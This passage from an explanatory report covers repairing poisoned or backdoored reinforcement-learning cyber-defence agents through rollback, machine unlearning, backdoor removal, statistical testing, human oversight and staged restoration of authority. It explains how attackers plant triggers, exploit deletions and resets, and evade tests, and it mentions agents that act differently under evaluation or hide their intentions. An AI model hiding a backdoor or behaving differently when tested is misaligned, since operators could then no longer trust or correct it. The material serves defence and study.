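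Sylvester and de Lemos (2025), at the University of Kent, studied the problem on the CAGE 2 network in *Knowledge Retention for Generic Reinforcement Learning Policies in Autonomous Cyber Defence*. An intruder on this network must get through a user subnet and an enterprise subnet to reach an operational server (*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*). They used two scripted intruders. Meander has no prior information about the layout and takes over each subnet before moving on, while BLine has information about the network and goes straight for the server. They trained a defender against one intruder for 600,000 steps and then against the other for 400,000.

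Their learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. They added a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which was a frozen copy of the defender from before the second stage. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For an action that the defender has just taken, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. The penalty is

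(r − 1) − ln r

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, about 0.19 when the action is half as likely under the new policy, and 1.4 when it is a tenth as likely. Sylvester and de Lemos multiplied the penalty by 0.002 and added the result to the quantity that training minimises.

The benefit was largest when the defender met BLine first and the network included simulated ordinary users. Scores closer to zero are better:

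| Training | Score against Meander | Score against BLine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, BLine only | −49.30 | −24.89 |
| Standard PPO, BLine then Meander | −29.99 | −70.01 |
| Modified PPO, BLine only | −39.72 | −24.56 |
| Modified PPO, BLine then Meander | −28.15 | −31.23 |

The defender trained with standard PPO improved against Meander but forgot much of what it had learned about BLine. The defender trained with the penalty improved equally well against Meander and forgot far less about BLine. Its combined score was −59.38, compared with −100.00 for standard PPO.

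Sylvester and de Lemos report an average improvement of 22.11 per cent across four comparisons, with gains of about 41, 31, 16 and 1.5 per cent. The smaller gains may be partly due to chance. Both versions should start from equally good defenders, because no reference policy exists in the first stage, but their combined scores at that stage already differed by up to ten points. The largest gain is well outside that range.

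The same experiments give an idea of how much performance a rollback can lose. On the network with ordinary users, a standard defender trained only on Meander scored −50.03 against BLine, and −19.20 after it had trained on BLine as well. Restoring a state from before the BLine training would lose all of that improvement, while a state saved a few days later, after the training, would keep it.

Since the method needs no stored experience, it also avoids training on a buffer that might be poisoned. However, the penalty preserves whatever the reference policy has learned. When Sylvester and de Lemos added a third intruder and set the penalty too high, damage from the earlier stages carried over, and the defender did worse against both old and new intruders. The penalty would presumably also preserve anything false that a poisoned reference policy had learned, so an operator would need a reference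 from a checkpoint that predates the suspected poisoning. With such a reference, the penalty might also help during replay by limiting how much doubtful events can change the agent's policy.

This protection is incomplete because the defender trains only against the new intruder. The penalty therefore applies only in situations that this intruder brings about, and the response to a rare, quite different attack could still deteriorate. The best strength for the penalty also varied with the intruders and the order in which they appeared. In one sequence of three intruders, the usual setting was too weak and the score against BLine fell from −20.94 to −37.39. The penalty will also slow the learning of new skills. The study did not involve poisoning.

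### Resets that the attacker wants

An organisation that rolls back its agent whenever it suspects poisoning gives attackers a way to do harm without teaching the agent anything false. If its rule is to go back 23 days after each alarm, an attacker who raises a convincing false alarm every 23 days keeps returning the agent to the same state, so it never retains anything new. One false alarm every 46 days erases half of what it learns.

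With Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, an attacker who can push the detector's false-alarm rate over the limit can force a reset and switch off learning at will. Staged errors of the kind Shan and colleagues warn about could have a similar effect. They could lead forensic tools to wrongly identify clean records from months ago as the cause, which would prompt a much longer rollback than necessary.

Requiring reliable alarms would stop some of this, but an attacker can also trigger a true alarm by poisoning the agent. Suppose the agent learned last week to block an exploit that the attacker still wants to use. The attacker plants a crude false lesson and deliberately leaves traces that date from two weeks ago. Investigators confirm the poisoning, the operators restore a state from before those traces, and the agent forgets how to block the exploit. The rule in the rollback model favours a rollback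 here because *p* is 1, but the model wrongly assumes that all the lost learning is equally valuable. None of the studies described here has tested such an attack.

An attacker gains less from forcing a reset if operators keep what they remove. If they quarantine the discarded agent and its records, they can bring it back when an alarm turns out to be false, and the attacker gains only the time the investigation takes. Operators can also store confirmed attacks outside the agent as simulated intrusions, and train every restored agent on them before it returns to service. The agent would then relearn how to block each exploit from a case that analysts have already checked. This retraining works only for attacks that someone has confirmed and reproduced, so an attacker would do best to force the reset soon after the agent has learned to block an exploit, before anyone has recorded it.

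## Removing false lessons while keeping the rest

Rollback discards everything the agent learned after its checkpoint, and replay may bring the poison back. *Unlearning* starts from a list of bad records and tries to remove only their influence on the model. Most methods come from privacy research, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company must also remove what its models learned from that data.

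*Exact* unlearning means that the repaired model could just as well have come from training without the deleted records. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different models, and the definition therefore compares probabilities. Let A be the learning algorithm, D the data, F the records to forget and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F)

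Retraining from scratch without F meets this definition automatically. *Approximate* unlearning adjusts the existing model until it behaves much like a retrained one, usually with much less computation. Some approximate methods have a proven limit on the remaining difference, but many of those for large neural networks do not.

### Retraining only part of the agent

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning by limiting how far each record's influence can spread.

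1. The operator splits the training data at random into *shards*, so that each record belongs to exactly one.
2. A separate model trains on each shard, and no information passes between the models.
3. Each shard consists of *slices*. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the software saves a copy before adding each slice.
4. In service, the models vote.
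5. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the copy saved before the record's slice.

Suppose 12,000 records are split into four shards of three slices each. Deleting a record affects only its own shard, so the operator retrains on at most 3,000 records. The three stages of training within that shard use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 records, or 6,000 in total. If the deleted record was in the last slice, the operator repeats only the last stage, which is half the work for that shard and an eighth of the work for all four. If it was in the first slice, the operator repeats all three stages, which is a quarter of the work for all four shards.

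Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues deleted 8 records from a set of shopping data 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 records from a set of photographed house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from an already trained model made the drop in accuracy considerably smaller. Sharding stops saving time once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards.

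Bourtoule and colleagues do not address poisoning, because their guarantee is stricter than a defender needs. SISA also suits poisoning less well than privacy requests, because poison is seldom a single record. If 40 poisoned records fall at random among 20 shards, about 17 shards will contain at least one. An operator could keep the poison together by grouping records by source before splitting them, but then each model would be trained on data from only part of the network. Ordering the slices by date is more practical, and lets the saved copies serve as ordinary checkpoints.

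According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also holds only if the choice of records to delete does not depend on the trained models. Investigators are likely to break this condition, because tracing a bad decision back to its causes, as forensic tools do, means choosing records based on how the model behaved. The paper restores a guarantee for such cases by drawing the shards independently of one another.

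### Deleted events and the history they caused

SISA can work for an agent that learns from a fixed store of episodes. But when an agent learns in service, its actions affect the data it later learns from, so deleting a poisoned event does not recover the data the agent would have collected without it.

The false lesson can survive even when investigators have a perfect list of bad records, as the Q-learning agent on the web server shows. At first the agent values restoring the server at −0.1 and waiting at about −0.17, so it restores. The intruder stages events that teach it to wait. An ordinary user then sets off a false alarm, the agent waits because of that training, and nothing bad happens. Investigators delete every event the intruder staged and retrain the agent from its original values on the remaining records. The record of the user's false alarm raises the value of waiting to about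 −0.05, so the retrained agent still waits.

An agent that had never encountered the intruder would have restored the server at that false alarm, learned nothing from it, and continued to restore. The user really did trigger the false alarm and the record of it is accurate, so the investigators had no reason to delete it. But the record shows the agent waiting only because the intruder had already changed its policy.

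*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) defines exact unlearning in a way that takes this into account. It treats each episode as a complete account of how the environment would have responded to every possible sequence of actions. Unlearning replaces the deleted episode with a neutral one, and the result, including all later policies and responses, must have the same distribution as if the neutral episode had been there from the start. This makes the missing history well defined, but a defender's log contains only the responses to actions the agent actually took.

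They also built a learner that needs little computation for such deletion. It adds noise to its running counts, so that replacing one episode changes the probabilities of its possible outputs by at most ρ. Over T episodes, a deletion is expected to take a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed for retraining. For a million episodes, this is about 19 per cent when ρ = 0.05 and about 4 per cent when ρ = 0.01. The noise slows learning, though, and the part of their bound on lost reward that depends on ρ is five times as large at ρ = 0.01 as at ρ = 0.05.

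The method works only for problems whose states fit in a table, and the operator must adopt it before training begins. It also assumes that the environment follows the same probabilities in every episode, which is not true when an intruder keeps a foothold.

### Forgetting an environment

Other RL methods remove larger units than single episodes. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained agents in many environments, such as mazes with different layouts, and then made them forget one. Their first method fine-tunes the agent to lower its value estimates in the environment to be forgotten while keeping those for the other environments constant. The second changes how that environment responds to actions, for example by adding obstacles, and trains the agent in the altered version. Each method used about a tenth of the samples that full retraining needs.

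Ye and colleagues count the agent as having forgotten an environment if it performs worse there. In a grid world, their first method raised the average number of steps to the target in the forgotten grid from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered the reward from −44 to −273.5, with little change in most of the other grids. Ye and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the forgotten environment from the agent's behaviour, and took a poor reconstruction as a sign of successful forgetting. Retraining from scratch without the environment failed by their standard, because the agent applied what it had learned in other grids and did almost as well as before.

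A poisoned defence agent should be judged by the opposite standard. Operators want it to lose the false lesson about the workstation and still defend the workstation well, so the retrained agent that Ye and colleagues counted as a failure would be a success. If an agent performed badly wherever poisoning occurred, the attacker would still achieve much of what they wanted.

*TrajDeleter* (2024) removes chosen trajectories from agents trained on stored data and includes a separate tool to check whether the agent has forgotten them. It too aims to worsen performance in situations linked to the deleted trajectories and leave it unchanged elsewhere. But the damage may spread to similar situations. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes an attacker who requests the deletion of one environment to ruin the agent's skill in a similar one. Likewise, making an agent forget one poisoned server might weaken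 its defence of every server running the same software.

### When investigators find only some of the poison

Privacy research assumes a complete list of records to delete, but an organisation investigating an attack will probably miss some of the poisoned records. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They measured success by accuracy on the kind of input that the poison affected and, separately, on everything else.

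Goel and colleagues tested five methods, including full retraining, on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the backdoor attack, 1 per cent of the training images contained a small white patch and the wrong label. In the other attack, half the images of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had their labels swapped. They gave each method between 10 and 100 per cent of the manipulated images, chosen at random.

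Even full retraining did not reduce the backdoor's effect when the list contained less than 80 per cent of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, about 100 missed images in a set of 50,000 were enough to preserve the backdoor. Exact unlearning of the listed records therefore does not guarantee that the false lesson is gone. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retraining with an incomplete list.

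One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor with only 10 per cent of the poisoned images identified. It estimates how important each weight is for the known bad examples and for the rest, and shrinks the weights where the ratio of the first to the second is high. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. SSD had no effect on the swapped labels. A few weights had importance ratios as high as 800 for the backdoor, but the ratios stayed below 200 for the swapped labels, which suggests that this error was spread across many weights.

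A backdoor in a defence agent might also depend on a few weights, but a general reluctance to restore machines probably would not. Investigators would rarely have a random sample of the poisoned records. They usually start from one incident and find records that resemble it, some of which will be clean. Goel and colleagues did not test lists that wrongly included clean examples.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers and is also designed to work from a partial list of the poisoned data. It removed more of the poison than SSD did and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

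### Failure with a complete list

A complete list of the poisoned records does not solve the problem for approximate methods. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight such methods the full list in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They tested the methods using ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 25,000 film reviews. Each method could use up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

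One attack lowered accuracy in general. The results after ten passes through the image data, with the full budget, varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy with 750 poisoned images (%) | Accuracy with 1,250 poisoned images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Continued training on the clean images | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Continued training of the last layers only | 71.2 | 63.8 |
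| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2 | 89.2 |

SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old answers on the poisoned images and keep its old answers on the others. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on the poisoned images, and here it left the classifier no better than random guessing among ten classes. The paper's title is too pessimistic about this attack, because simply continuing to train on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy.

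Attacks with a narrower aim were harder to undo. In one, altered training images made the classifier mislabel particular test images. In another, GPT-2 learned to give a chosen answer about any review that contained a trigger word such as "Disney". With 1.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, no method fully removed the effects. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of the attack on the image classifier but not of the one on GPT-2.

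Pawelczyk and colleagues also added faint random noise to some training examples. The noise hardly affected accuracy but left a measurable trace in the model. No method fully removed the trace, even though a standard test of whether a model had trained on a given example suggested that most of the methods had worked.

Experiments on simpler linear models support two explanations for why unlearning can fail to remove the effects of poisoned examples. The first is that poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that they move it in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data doesn't move it back. The second explanation fits backdoors in RL, because ordinary experience never includes the trigger.

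Newer work has not overturned these findings. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that an unlearned model and a retrained one can still be told apart on slightly altered test inputs, even if all the training data were clean. A repaired agent might therefore respond correctly to the exact events that poisoned it but not to close variants.

### Deletions that help the attacker

An attacker can also plan for the deletion. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that learn from stored data, in which the attacker plants two sets of trajectories with the same trigger. One set pairs the trigger with bad actions and high rewards, and the other pairs it with good actions and equally high rewards. While both are present, they compete and the trigger has less effect. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the second set, and the backdoor can take over. The concealment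 was imperfect in one robot-control test, where the trigger lowered returns by 26 per cent before the deletion. The idea comes from *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues), which demonstrated it on classifiers.

An intruder cannot ask a company's security team to delete data, but might make the harmless half of the records look suspicious enough for investigators to remove it. An operator should therefore retest the agent after every deletion. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes simpler sabotage, in which the attacker supplies data that makes later unlearning slow and computationally intensive.

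### Repair without a list

Sometimes operators know that an agent misbehaves but cannot tell which records taught it to. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the agent, which means continuing its training on episodes they trust, such as simulated intrusions.

The backdoored agent on the three-machine network shows the limits of fine-tuning on trusted episodes. It had learned to wait when an alert on the workstation came with a pattern of three requests to the time server. If the agent stores its values in a table, trusted episodes without the pattern never change the entries for alerts that include it, so the backdoor survives any amount of this fine-tuning. A neural network shares weights between situations, so fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor by accident. It may also weaken good skills in the same way. Sylvester and de Lemos found that training a defender against one intruder badly damaged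 its response to another.

Studies of language models conflict on whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety fine-tuning did not thoroughly override them. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks did remove them, even though the new data did not directly override the trigger. The paper notes that its backdoors were unlike anything in the harmless data, and that it used a stricter measure of a successful attack. If an attack counts as successful only when the model reproduces a long sequence exactly, even slight damage to the backdoor may count as removal.

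*Selective Amnesia* (2022) removes a backdoor by making a classifier forget. It trains the classifier on a few clean examples with random labels, which disrupts both the backdoor and the useful skills, and then restores the useful skills. Using 0.1 per cent of the clean training data, it took under a minute and scored about 90 per cent on a measure of how faithfully a repair recovers the original model without the backdoor. Earlier methods took around an hour and scored between 50 and a little over 70 per cent. For a defence agent, random actions in a simulator could replace the random labels, but the agent would then also have to relearn its responses to every rare intrusion.

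*Pruning* removes or weakens the neurons that seem responsible for the false lesson. One way to find them, described in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024), is to train the model to do badly on a few clean examples and compare its weights before and after. Vyas's detector, which finds neurons that react to a trigger, could also supply candidates. Pruning may harm a small defence agent more than a large image classifier, because each neuron is a larger share of a network with only a few thousand weights.

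*Corrective training* targets the false lesson. If operators know the trigger, they can simulate intrusions that include it. Suppose the backdoored agent values waiting at 0.5 and restoring at −2.05 when the trigger is present. In each simulated intrusion, it tries both actions once from the same alert and learns that restoring leads to a clean network, while waiting leaves the intruder in place. With the learning rate of 0.1, it again prefers restoring after eight simulated intrusions. Its values for alerts without the trigger stay the same.

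*PolicyCleanse* (2022) applies this approach to RL agents. It identifies the trigger and collects episodes in which the agent misbehaves. It then replaces the agent's actions in those episodes with ones that bring a higher return, and retrains the agent on the corrected episodes. A clean agent can also supply the replacement actions, so an old checkpoint could be useful even if it is too outdated to return to service.

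When the trigger is unknown, operators can search for inputs that act like one. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, express this as a contest over a small set of clean examples:

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of the average error of model θ on x + δ

Here x is a clean example and δ is a change applied to every example. The inner search finds the change that causes the most errors, and the outer one adjusts the model so that its output is correct despite that change. In tests against eleven backdoor attacks on two image datasets, the method usually did better than the best of six other defences and was otherwise comparable.

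Transferring this to network defence would be difficult. An image of a cat still shows a cat after a small change, so the correct label is known. But a change in a few alert bits can mean that another machine really is compromised, which changes the right action. The search would have to be limited to differences that should not matter, such as harmless requests to the time server, and somebody would have to decide which differences qualify.

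### Comparison with full retraining

Full retraining is still the standard for judging these methods, even though it fails when the list of bad records is incomplete. The table compares the methods for a defence agent, but its entries for resources needed and skill lost come mainly from image and language models.

| Method | What operators must know | Cost | Good skill lost | Assurance gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
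| Full retraining on the remaining records | Nearly all the bad records | Highest | Only what the deleted records taught | Certain removal of those records, but not of later ones they caused |
| SISA | Nearly all the bad records | 22 to 74 per cent of retraining in the tests, plus storage | Under 2 points of accuracy on easy tasks, up to 19 on a hard one | Same as full retraining, if the choice of deletions does not depend on the models |
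| Approximate unlearning | Nearly all the bad records | Up to 10 per cent of retraining in the tests | From very little to almost everything | None without testing |
| SSD | A representative sample of the bad records | Low | 3 to 9 points of accuracy | None without testing, and weak against widespread errors |
| Fine-tuning | Which episodes to trust | Low to moderate | Skills that those episodes do not exercise | Little against a hidden trigger |
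| Pruning | Which neurons to suspect | Low | Whatever else those neurons do | None without testing |
| Corrective training | The trigger, or a good way to search for it | Moderate | Little, if the trigger is distinctive | Good for the triggers tried, none for others |

The evidence for RL agents is much thinner than the table might suggest. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's guarantee covers small tabular problems, while Ye et al. and *TrajDeleter* measured forgetting, not recovery from an attack. *PolicyCleanse* is the most direct evidence that a backdoored RL agent can be repaired. *BAFFLE* (2022), a study of backdoors in stored RL data, recommends unlearning but warns that existing methods may fail to find the backdoor. None of these studies repaired a poisoned network-defence agent.

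Most unlearning research was motivated by the computation needed for retraining, but this matters less for the defence agents in current experiments. An operator can retrain an agent as small as the winning CAGE 2 entry in a simulator. Retraining would remove everything the agent learned from the poisoned network, including the site-specific knowledge that justified learning in service, such as which alerts the nightly backup causes. Unlearning is worth the additional uncertainty mainly when the agent has a lot of such knowledge and no simulator can reproduce it.

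## Testing the agent and restoring its authority

After any repair, operators have to decide what the agent may again do on its own. That decision depends on trust, which here means having evidence that the agent will act well in stated conditions and matching its authority to that evidence. For example, if the agent restored a workstation in time in 99 per cent of simulated intrusions of six known kinds, operators have support for letting it restore workstations during such intrusions, but not for letting it isolate the database or for relying on it against a seventh kind.

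Lohn and colleagues recommended setting such thresholds in their 2023 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute. They suggested levels of autonomy like those for self-driving cars, each with its own testing requirements. The level would depend on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. The specialists they interviewed wanted the agent to perform well, but also wanted operators to be able to review its decisions afterwards and to redirect or stop it.

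Kott expects people to build trust in the agent gradually, by watching it until it appears to do the right things for the right reasons. But operators' confidence can also grow during months when nobody attacks, and they would then trust a backdoored agent as much as a clean one.

### Four kinds of test

Operators can use the same tests to look for poisoning and to check a repair. The most familiar test is to run a fixed set of attack scenarios after every update and compare the results with earlier ones. The set should include ordinary activity such as backups, because an agent that has learned to isolate healthy machines might still do very well against intruders. This test would expose general damage like that in Han and colleagues' experiments, but it misses whatever the scenarios leave out. It also loses much of its value if operators retrain the agent on the same scenarios, since the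 agent can then pass by learning those particular cases.

Another test runs the agent and an older checkpoint on the same stored observations and lists every case in which they choose differently. Analysts do not need to know the right answers in advance. If the two disagree on 0.5 per cent of a day's 17,280 observations, analysts have about 86 cases to examine. Stored events have an advantage over new scenarios for finding a backdoor planted in service. The attacker had to show the agent the trigger to teach it, so the telemetry from that period should contain the trigger. In the earlier workstation example, the two would disagree only on alerts that came with three requests to the time server, where the older checkpoint would restore the machine and the current agent would wait.

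The comparison can't detect a false lesson that both copies learned, such as a backdoor from initial training. When the copies disagree, the newer one may have learned something false or something useful, so analysts still have to judge which copy is right in each kind of disagreement.

A trigger search makes many small changes to an observation and looks for those that alter the agent's choice of action. In the version of CAGE 2 with 52-bit observations, there are 23,478 ways to change up to three bits of one observation. Lohn and colleagues found that agents for this kind of simulator took about a millisecond to choose an action. At that speed, trying them all takes about 23 seconds for one observation and about six and a half hours for a thousand.

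Triggers that unfold over time are harder to find. If the agent uses its last ten observations, it has 520 bits of input, and trying every change of up to three bits takes more than six hours from a single starting point. Many of the changes this search finds will be harmless, because a new alert should sometimes change the agent's response. The search can find only the kinds of trigger that its designers thought to include.

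Operators can also ask the agent to explain its decisions. For a reinforcement-learning agent, an explanation may be a list of the readings that most influenced a choice, and for a language-model agent it may be the written reasoning. If the explanation gives traffic to the time server as the main reason for ignoring an alert on the workstation, an analyst has a lead to investigate. But this works only when the analyst examines a decision that involved the trigger. An explanation can also be convincing and wrong, like the well-researched false diagnoses in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments.

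In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies warn that language-model agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions. The agencies recommend varying the timing and conditions of tests, and checking whether an agent's actions match its stated plans.

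### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of episodes. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1 per cent. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. To support a rate of 0.1 per cent, operators need about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure in 300 raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

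Real incidents seldom provide enough cases. If an agent handled both of last year's intrusions well, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on its failure rate. Simulated tests can be more numerous but provide less evidence if they are too similar. Suppose 300 tests consist of 30 small variations on each of ten scenarios, and all the variations of a scenario have the same outcome. The operators then have only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26 per cent if the agent passes all of them.

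Repeated attempts at repair also weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose operators repair an agent ten times, and each version still fails in 1 per cent of episodes. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 new tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. Operators who put that version into service because it passed would overestimate its reliability. They should record the failed attempts and require more tests after each one.

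The bound also applies only to episodes like the ones in the tests. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one test episode in a million, and the agent always fails when it does. Then 300 tests have a 99.97 per cent chance of never including the trigger. Operators would need about three million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

That many tests may be feasible in a simple simulator. In Lohn and colleagues' measurements, the simulator and agent together took about four milliseconds per step. At 100 steps per episode, 300 tests take about two minutes and three million take about two weeks on one machine. But the simulator must be able to produce the trigger. If it doesn't model requests to the time server, no number of tests will reveal a backdoor that depends on them.

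If the agent makes no other mistakes, its average failure rate is one in a million, which looks excellent. However, the attacker chooses when to use the trigger. The average is

P(trigger) × P(failure with trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(failure without trigger)

The first probability is one in a million in random tests, but it is 1 in an episode that the attacker prepares, and the agent is then certain to fail. Operators therefore need to know the failure rate under the worst conditions an attacker can create, not the average over ordinary conditions.

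If testers know the trigger, they can include it in every test, and 300 tests without a failure then support an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate when the trigger is present. They cannot get a similar bound for an unknown trigger from random tests, so they have to limit how much harm the agent could do if one exists.

### When people should intervene

Letting a person approve or override the agent's decisions could limit the harm, but Kott argues against this when decisions have to be fast. He compares the agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road. The passenger has probably driven less since buying the car and is likely to be less alert and capable than the automatic system, so the passenger had better not take the controls. Kott thinks a person would do even worse in cyber-defence, where events are too brief and there is too much information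 for a person to handle.

He would have people influence the agent in other ways. Before deployment, they would set its goals, choose the training data and write the tests. After deployment, they would watch its behaviour and, without rushing, change its goals and constraints or give it more examples to learn from. The agent could keep working while they did this.

This argument depends on the agent's training being sound. If someone has taught the car to ignore pedestrians in red coats, the passenger should brake. Poisoning can also defeat the slower kinds of supervision that Kott prefers. Suppose an intruder breaks back in after every restoration, teaching the agent that restoring a server leads to another compromise. If the operators then raise the penalty for a compromised host and retrain the agent on its stored records, restoring looks even worse and the agent prefers waiting more strongly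 than before. Additional examples will help only if they are free of poison, and the people who choose them may be relying on the same misleading telemetry.

The evidence on human oversight of these agents is weak on both sides. Some of the specialists Lohn and colleagues interviewed warned that cyber operations could become too fast for people, which supports Kott's argument. But Lohn and colleagues also point out that large file transfers take time and that automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection, so people could handle some tasks at their own speed and guide the agent through others. Kott argues mainly by analogy, Lohn and colleagues rely on interviews, and neither measures how often a human veto improves a defence agent's decisions.

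The right amount of supervision seems to depend on how likely the agent is to act wrongly, as a calculation with invented numbers suggests. Suppose waiting for approval causes 5 units of harm per action, a wrong action causes 100, and the reviewer stops 80 per cent of wrong actions without blocking any good ones. If 1 per cent of the agent's actions are wrong, approval prevents an average of 0.8 units of harm per action, which doesn't justify the delay. If suspected poisoning raises the share to 20 per cent, approval prevents 16 units. Approval is worthwhile when more than 6.25 per cent of actions are wrong. Kott's advice may therefore suit a well-tested agent but not the same agent in the week after an attack.

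A reviewer who sees only an agent's requests for approval to isolate or restore machines will not notice if the agent has learned to wait, because it will make no requests. A separate program should therefore notify someone whenever a serious alert gets no response.

Operators also need a way to stop a suspect agent altogether, not just question a single decision. Kott accepts that safety may occasionally require an agent to contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations that use such agents in cyber-defence to be able to interrupt or halt them where necessary.

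### Official guidance on recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a preliminary draft that covers recovery of AI used for cyber-defence. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, list measures under the headings of an existing NIST framework. Put in order, the ones that matter most for a poisoned agent are:

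1. Quickly remove the compromised agent's autonomy and privileges.
2. Examine the model's logs and the records of where its data came from, to find the root cause.
3. Remove that cause, including any poisoned training data.
4. Test the saved models and data sets for poisoning or drift before using them.
5. Return to a safer checkpoint or retrain the model.
6. Check the restored model and its data for remaining poison, and confirm that measures such as accuracy and the false-positive rate are back to the expected level.
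7. Only then declare that the system is operating normally.

Megas and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a rollback, and telling the people affected which version is running and how long the automated defences will remain off. Step 6 rightly checks for remaining poison separately from normal performance, since a backdoored agent can have the expected accuracy. But the draft doesn't specify how many tests to run or what failure rate is acceptable, so each organisation has to decide for itself.

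The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is broader and deals mainly with language-model agents. The partners include the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which announced the guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The agencies recommend preparing and testing procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, and keeping earlier versions so that operators can restore known good behaviour. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs, which would help investigators rely on those logs after an attack.

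The agencies acknowledge that current evaluation methods for these agents can overlook critical problems and make reliable validation nearly impossible. They advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would hardly include isolating a production server. An organisation that gives a language-model agent full authority over its network would therefore exceed this advice.

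### Returning authority in stages

The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and independence gradually and loses them again after failures. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar advice from the Australian directorate, that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. After a suspected poisoning, a staged return might look like this:

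| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Receive live events and record the action it would choose | Analysts can explain its disagreements with the defence in service | The effects of its own actions |
| Recommend | Propose actions to an analyst | Later investigations support its proposals and its decisions to wait | Mistakes that the analyst also makes |
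| Reversible actions | Raise logging, plant decoys, or isolate a workstation for ten minutes | Clean results in simulated intrusions and ordinary activity | Triggers that nobody has tried |
| Full authority | Take approved kinds of action on specified machines without asking | Regular retesting to keep this authority | Triggers that nobody has tried |

Operators should keep the agent's learning off during the first stages, or let it learn only from reviewed records. Otherwise, an attacker could poison it again before it returns to full service.

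The length of each stage should depend on how many relevant cases it provides. If the network produces five workstation alerts a day, the agent encounters 300 in two months. With two real intrusions a year, it would take 150 years to encounter 300, so most of the evidence about serious attacks has to come from attacks staged as tests.

The agencies suggest classifying actions by their likely impact and by how easily operators can undo them. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. A defence agent's actions can be hard to classify because operators can reconnect an isolated web server but can't recover the sales lost while it was offline. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, because an intruder may copy the customer database in the meantime.

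An attacker who has planted a backdoor can keep the trigger hidden through all four stages, so even an agent with full authority needs limits that it can't change. For example, operators might allow it to isolate at most three machines an hour and require a second check before it cuts off the database. The first limit reduces the damage from a trigger that makes the agent disrupt its own network. It doesn't help against a trigger that makes the agent wait, so the separate program that reports unanswered alerts should keep running permanently.

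### Fallback rules and voting

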